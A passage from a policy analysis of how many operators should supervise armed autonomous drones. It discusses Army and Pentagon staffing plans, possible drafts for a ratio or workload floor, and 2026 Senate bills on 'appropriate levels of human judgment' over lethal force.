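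The manager's portfolio covers the smaller classes of drone, most unmanned boats, ground robots and swarm software, but excludes existing major acquisition programs. The manager is therefore responsible for many of the systems that the statutory manpower estimate never covered and that one person is most likely to supervise in large numbers.

The services have also started to add staff for autonomous systems. On 1 October 2026, the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered a new command for autonomous systems (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). He also told the Army's manpower office to add drone and robotics specialists to all applicable units. The Army already had both specialties, one for enlisted soldiers who operate tactical drones and one for warrant officers who work as robotics technicians. Its force management office must quickly work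 out how autonomous systems will fit into at least six types of unit, including armor, aviation and engineers.

This is good evidence that Army leaders don't expect the drones to run themselves. A new post in a unit's official documents is also more durable than a commander's improvised roster, because the Army will try to fill it. But the order, as Scanlon describes it, doesn't tie the number of specialists to the number of drones. A company that gained two specialists and eight drones would have four drones per specialist, but with eighty drones it would have forty per specialist, unless other soldiers shared the work.

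Timing is also a problem. Telle wants the Army to prioritize buying and fielding several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal 2028 at the latest. Directive 1100.4 requires the services to identify new manpower needs early enough for the personnel system to recruit people, train them and move them to units. A factory can double its output of small drones faster than the Army can produce experienced warrant officers, so units will probably have more machines than specialists in the meantime.

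The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change who makes these decisions. Hegseth proposed it on 30 September 2026, and each service will set up its own component under it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The memo that Vincent obtained sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to be able to start work. Congress has to authorize a new command of this kind. If it doesn't act, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

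Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities". Normally, the services recruit, train and equip people, and the combatant commands use them. If the new command did some of both, the organization that used the drones might also write the procedures that set their crew requirements. This could help, because a commander who saw operators struggling could ask for more posts without first persuading another organization. It could also remove an independent check, since the command could lower the required crew when it ran short of people. Special Operations Command has long combined the two roles, but the arrangement would be new for a force built around large numbers of cheap drones.

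According to a description Vincent quotes, the command's approved mission includes integrating the force with industry, building "scalable, cost-effective" unmanned capabilities and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Operators are part of the American cost, so a drone that needs a quarter of a soldier's attention is cheaper to use than one that needs half, and a headquarters with this mission will have good reason to prefer it.

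### For and against leaving it to commanders

Commanders know things that manpower officials can't, such as whether tonight's target is a radar on an empty hill or a truck in a market, which operators are tired, and whether the enemy is jamming the radio. One experienced operator may safely watch eight drones when the target is the radar, while two may struggle with three drones when it is the truck. A staffing minimum set in Washington five years earlier for an average mission would require too many operators for the first mission and too few for the second.

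A rule that requires two soldiers to stay at consoles also makes them unavailable to guard the base or treat the wounded, and only someone on the spot can compare these needs. Commanders already make decisions of this kind about every other weapon, and they answer for the results under the law of war. If a service trusts officers to order attacks, it can reasonably let them decide how many people to assign to a weapon.

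These arguments are persuasive for decisions that commanders actually make, but in the example of the twelve drones, the commander made only the last one, lending two soldiers to the guard. Without that loan, each operator would still have had more than six drones on average, because other people had funded four posts too few and left two of the funded posts empty. Leaving operator ratios "to the commander" often means that the commander takes responsibility for ratios set by the budget.

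The Navy has already had this problem with ships. In the 2000s it reduced crews to save money, under a policy called optimal manning. In May 2017 the Government Accountability Office reported on the results, citing a 2014 Navy study in which sailors were on duty for an average of 108 hours a week, compared with a standard of about 80. Over the next few months, the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed 17 sailors. Investigators found failures of training, seamanship and leadership as well as fatigue, so smaller crews were at most part of the cause. But the captains had not chosen the size of their crews and had no simple way to increase it.

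A captain can see that sailors are exhausted. Overload at a drone console can be harder to notice, because operators may not know they missed an alert, and a commander who sees twelve drones flying and targets destroyed has little reason to suspect a problem. People use discretion best when they get quick, accurate feedback. For operator workload, the unit would have to record response times and someone would have to review them.

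The services don't rely on discretion alone where they have long experience of fatigue. The Air Force has a 12-hour rest rule for pilots, and someone more senior than the squadron commander has to approve exceptions. This is presumably because a commander with an urgent mission and a tired pilot is badly placed to judge the risk, and a commander who has only one drone operator for an urgent mission is in much the same position.

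Despite this comparison, local knowledge still justifies some discretion, such as letting a commander depart from a planned crew on a particular night. But it is a poor reason for a service to have no planned crew, or to fund fewer people than its own estimate requires, because the officials who make those decisions are no closer to the battlefield than the people who would write a rule.

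## How a floor could be written, and what Congress has proposed

A rule on operators has to give commanders some flexibility in an emergency and still stop a service from planning for too few people. The drafts below try to do this in four ways. A useful test case for each is the Army's team of twelve attack drones, which was designed for three operators but may end up being flown by one.

### A fixed ratio

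The simplest draft would read: "No operator may supervise more than four armed drones at the same time."

A sergeant could enforce this rule by counting operators and drones, without finding a test report or arguing about what is appropriate. The rule would also make a shortage of operators visible, because drones without enough operators would have to stay on the ground.

A unit could get around the rule by putting a cook with a week's training at a second console. A service could buy ten drones as one "swarm" and count them as a single weapon. Careful drafting would close those loopholes, but the word "supervise" is a harder problem. A service that found the cap too tight could buy drones that need no supervision, so the rule would give it a reason to remove the operator altogether.

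The main objection to a numerical floor is that weapons and missions differ too much for one number. The evidence may be thin even for a single weapon, since the students who repeated the Tomahawk experiment did not confirm the sailors' limit. An enemy could also exploit a known limit, although the department could prevent this by publishing the rule and classifying the number.

### A minimum of attention

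A workload floor could read: "An operator must have at least 30 seconds to examine each proposed target, and may not be busy for more than 70% of any hour."

This would catch reflexive approval, which a ratio misses if four drones propose targets quickly. The 70% cap would also count work unrelated to armed drones, such as chat messages from headquarters or the unarmed reconnaissance drones that the directive excludes.

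The draft is less strict than it sounds. Suppose each drone proposes a target every ten minutes and the operator spends 30 seconds on each target. Twelve drones would propose 72 targets an hour, which would take 36 minutes, or 60% of the operator's time. One operator could therefore fly all twelve alone and comply with the draft. A minimum of one minute per target would reduce the limit to seven drones.

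A service could evade the time rule by having the software lock the "approve" button for 30 seconds while the operator looks at another screen. One approval could also cover a whole group of vehicles.

Some attacks don't leave 30 seconds for each target. In the earlier example, twelve missiles reach a ship in 83 seconds, but this rule would require six minutes. Ship-defense weapons would need an exception, and other services would soon ask for one too. Time alone doesn't produce good judgment either, as the loss of the Tornado showed.

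### Proof that operators can intervene

A stricter performance standard could read: "Before fielding a weapon, the service must show in realistic tests, with the largest number of weapons planned for each operator, that operators stop at least 95% of mistaken attacks in time."

The directive already defines supervised weapons by an operator's ability to stop them in time. This draft would add the number of weapons in the test and the share of failures the department will accept, which the definition lacks. A very good console could let a service assign more weapons to each operator, while a service with a poor console would fail even with a large crew. In the queue example, even the full crew of three would fail, because it responds too late to about a quarter of alerts.

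The testing is practical for a system that will stay in service for years. If operators stop 59 staged mistakes in a row, testers can be 95% confident that operators would stop at least 95% of such mistakes. If operators miss one, testers need 93 attempts to reach the same confidence. The best objection to the draft is probably that a cheap drone may be obsolete within months, so a long series of tests could use up much of its useful life.

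A service could still make the test easy. Operators who know that the testers have staged 59 mistakes will be looking for them, unlike a soldier who has watched the drones get everything right for three weeks. The service could also define "in time" loosely, or plan for four drones per operator and later assign twelve.

### A recorded ratio

A rule against that last trick could read: "Every approval, and every finding that a weapon needs no senior review, must state the maximum number of weapons per operator. A unit may exceed that number for up to 24 hours, and for longer only with permission from a higher headquarters."

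This would cover both the lone soldier on the second day and the increase from four drones per operator to twenty, which is not on the directive's list of changes that require a new review.

The draft alone sets only a procedural requirement, because a service could write "up to 100" in the approval papers. Once those papers contain a sensible number, the requirement works as a staffing floor for that weapon. Units could abuse the 24-hour allowance by starting a new period every night, so a drafter would have to limit how often they may use it.

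The objection is that crews must adapt faster than senior officials can hold reviews. The draft addresses most of this by letting a higher headquarters approve temporary changes, as the Air Force does with its rest rules for pilots. In a long battle that headquarters may grant every request, but someone will still have made and recorded each decision.

The most workable rule would probably combine the recorded ratio with the proof of timely intervention. The test would give each weapon its own number, which the department could keep secret, and the record would keep that number from gradually rising. Someone would still have to choose the 95% figure. The combination would also do little about weapons that nobody is meant to supervise, so the department would need a separate rule for those on how much a commander must know at launch.

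### What Congress already requires

Congress has so far legislated on notice and reporting. The Congressional Research Service lists three provisions, all in annual defense authorization acts:

| Provision | What the congressional defense committees receive |
|---|---|
| Section 251, fiscal 2024 act | Notice of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, with a description and the reasons |
| Section 1066, fiscal 2025 act | An annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, through 31 December 2029 |
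| Section 1061, fiscal 2026 act | Notice of any waiver issued under the directive |

These procedural requirements cover what the department must tell Congress and don't regulate what operators do. If the update that President Trump ordered removed "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the directive, the department would comply with section 251 by telling the committees and explaining why. The annual report would be a natural place to list each approved weapon's operator ratio, but the department doesn't have to include it.

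### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026 with its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act. The draft would essentially ban using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

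Arms Control Today quotes more of the wording, which would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Relevant systems would have to be "designed and employed" so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

The proposed verbs are better than the directive's "designed to allow". "Ensure personnel exercise" would make the department responsible for whether people use their judgment, and "employed" covers how a unit crews the weapon. Someone who objected to the soldier with twelve drones would no longer have to show that the crew plan is part of the weapon's design.

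The committee text also requires that systems allow supervision, provide a way to intervene, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon's test office would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions, and a central repository would collect reports of failures and near misses, which could eventually supply the missing evidence on overload. But none of the requirements in Arms Control Today's account sets an operator ratio or a minimum time per decision.

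The committee's summary, which Breaking Defense quotes in *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026), described the provisions as "specifying standards for human judgment". NOTUS found that the text does not detail what that judgment would look like.

The committee wrote numerical minimums for other things. The table of contents of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the bill that contains these provisions, lists an increase in the minimum number of amphibious warfare ships and a prohibition on reducing the number of personnel assigned to a service review agency, which is a staffing floor for an office. These examples show that a defense authorization act can contain a floor. They don't prove that the committee rejected one for operators, because ships and office posts are much easier to count than the attention a drone needs.

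### The bills behind the text

According to Just Security, five senators introduced military AI bills in May and June 2026. Arms Control Today reports that the committee text largely follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed and takes substantial portions from one by Mark Kelly, also a Democrat.

Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines its central term as the ability of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency". This includes the ability to understand the weapon's situation and to supervise, intervene in or terminate its use of force. An overloaded operator arguably lacks this ability. But the duties to allow supervision and intervention apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". The second qualifier is nearly circular, because a military service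 could design a weapon for use without supervision and then argue that supervision is inappropriate for it.

The bill's testing provisions are more promising. The test director would have to certify weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision and, within 18 months, publish standards that include benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". Such a benchmark could serve as the proof of timely intervention. Operators could also report inadequate interfaces without fear of reprisal, which might be the quickest way for officials in Washington to learn that twelve drones are too many. However, the bill requires retesting only after a significant software update or a change in operational environment, so cutting the crew from three to one would not trigger it. The work would also fall to an office that has lost most of its staff.

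Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, took a stricter approach in the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). Her bill would ban autonomous weapons except for a few classes, mostly ones that the directive already exempts from senior review. Congress could authorize others by a joint resolution that names the weapon and expires after three years. The department's request would have to describe the "appropriate levels of human judgment" for that weapon. None of the other proposals requires anyone to write down what the phrase means for a particular weapon.

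Gillibrand's bill would also apply to software that proposes targets, which the directive may not cover. For such software and for autonomous weapons, the department would have to identify an accountable decision-maker, or a chain of them, with the "authority and practical ability" to stop the system. The word "practical" is useful for limiting workload, because a soldier who has a working stop button for each of twelve drones but can't reach the right one in time has the authority without the practical ability. However, the requirement applies only "as appropriate to the application", and a chain of decision-makers might satisfy it even if the soldier at the console could not.

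Before fielding one of the excepted weapons, the department would have to send Congress a description of its "operator supervision concept" and any substantial modifications since the last certification. The bill lists the same five modifications as the directive, and neither list includes a change of crew. Adding "the maximum number of systems per operator" to the description and "operator ratio" to the list would bring the bill close to requiring a recorded ratio.

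The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would make one officer answerable for each engagement or class of engagements. This "designated commander" must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". The bill defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who could be a general with thousands of weapons. At the Iran campaign's rate of about 340 targets a day, a general who worked twelve hours and did nothing else would have about two minutes for each target. In practice, the general would approve classes of attack in advance, and the operator's workload would not change.

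Schiff's bill would also restore the 2012 rule that an unmanned weapon may not choose new targets after losing contact with its operator. It would require records of what operators did, detailed enough to review an attack afterward. Such records could show that a soldier approved 200 targets in an hour. The bill's monitoring clause covers changes to design and environment, but not changes to crews.

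Other proposals limit what AI may do. Sen. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, would prohibit three uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). The House's version of the defense act would instead require guidelines for AI that supports or influences decisions about force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, that the House draft failed to strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons themselves.

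| Proposal | Kind of rule | Would it stop one soldier from flying all twelve drones? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee text | Performance standard with procedural requirements | Only if someone finds the soldier's judgment below an "appropriate" level |
| Kelly | Performance standard with wide exceptions | Perhaps, if a benchmark for team performance is strict |
| Gillibrand | Performance standard, with a ban on most autonomous weapons | Perhaps, through "practical ability" |
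| Schiff | Performance standard with a duty to keep records | Probably not, though the records might expose the problem |
| Slotkin | Prohibitions on particular uses | No |
| House text on AI guidelines | Procedural requirement | No |

The proposal closest to a workload floor is in a letter to Congress rather than a bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter, whose signatories asked that a human operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Requiring information as well as time improves on a simple timer, and would have been relevant to the Patriot crew. But "enough", like "appropriate", needs a number. Requiring a person to approve every target would also forbid the automatic mode of a ship's defensive gun unless Congress added an exception.

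### Would a statute add a floor or only protect the phrase?

Enacting the committee's text would mainly make the requirement harder to repeal, since the department could no longer drop it by amending its own directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) concluded in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's provision would effectively override the revision Trump ordered. That is true only where the two conflict, so a revision could still keep the phrase and loosen whatever the statute doesn't mention.

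The statute would arguably do more than this, because its verbs are stronger and apply after fielding as well as before. Officials would also have to defend the operator ratio to committees that can withhold money.

But codifying the phrase could entrench the department's flexible reading of it. Lawyers often presume that when Congress adopts a term with an established official meaning, it adopts that meaning too. If Congress enacts "appropriate" without defining it, the department can cite the government's 2018 statement at the UN and argue that Congress knew what it was adopting. The committee text would also codify the existing review process. If that includes the list of changes that trigger a new review, the list's omission of crew changes would become law and be harder to correct.

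On balance, the statute would turn a weak performance standard into a somewhat stronger one, but would not create a staffing or workload floor. Courts are unlikely to set one, because judges rarely second-guess how the military uses its weapons and few people would be able to sue.

### Positions and prospects

Horowitz supports legislation, and told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions about force. This fits with his calm about the revision, since a statute would protect the principle whoever runs the department. His support does not imply a limit on operator ratios, since he accepts that a commander can exercise human judgment by authorizing a mission.

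Gallego worried that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to kill and therefore "easier for you to go to war". A week after writing to Hegseth, he told NOTUS he had received no answer. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that he expected the revision to increase the risk of harm to civilians. It also quoted Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, on the vague promise of "rigorous oversight" in Trump's memorandum: "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems." That is often true, although those who deploy the systems also have honest reasons to want flexibility. Rounds, the Republican senator who worried about policies going out of date, added that lawmakers have to consider what adversaries are doing.

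The administration does not appear to have published a formal objection to the human-judgment provisions. It generally prefers to remove barriers to deployment, which suggests that it would resist a fixed ratio, but the committee's wording is close enough to existing policy that the department could accept it with little difficulty. The committee's Republican majority put the text in its base bill, and Arms Control Today notes that the bill also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

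The bill has met more opposition than these provisions. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June. Kelly voted against it even though it included his own provision, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency over the war with Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that a Senate vote to limit debate on taking up the bill failed, 50 to 46, on 14 July. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July and combined it with a voter-eligibility act, which the Senate would also have to consider.

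Outside groups were still trying to influence the final bill in October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees, and the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust safeguards. By early December, no public record had surfaced that the Senate had passed the bill or that it had become law. Such a delay is not unusual. Since fiscal 1977, these acts have become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, and 5 December was day 65. But the bill will lapse if it is unfinished when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and negotiators could still drop or rewrite the human-judgment provisions before then.
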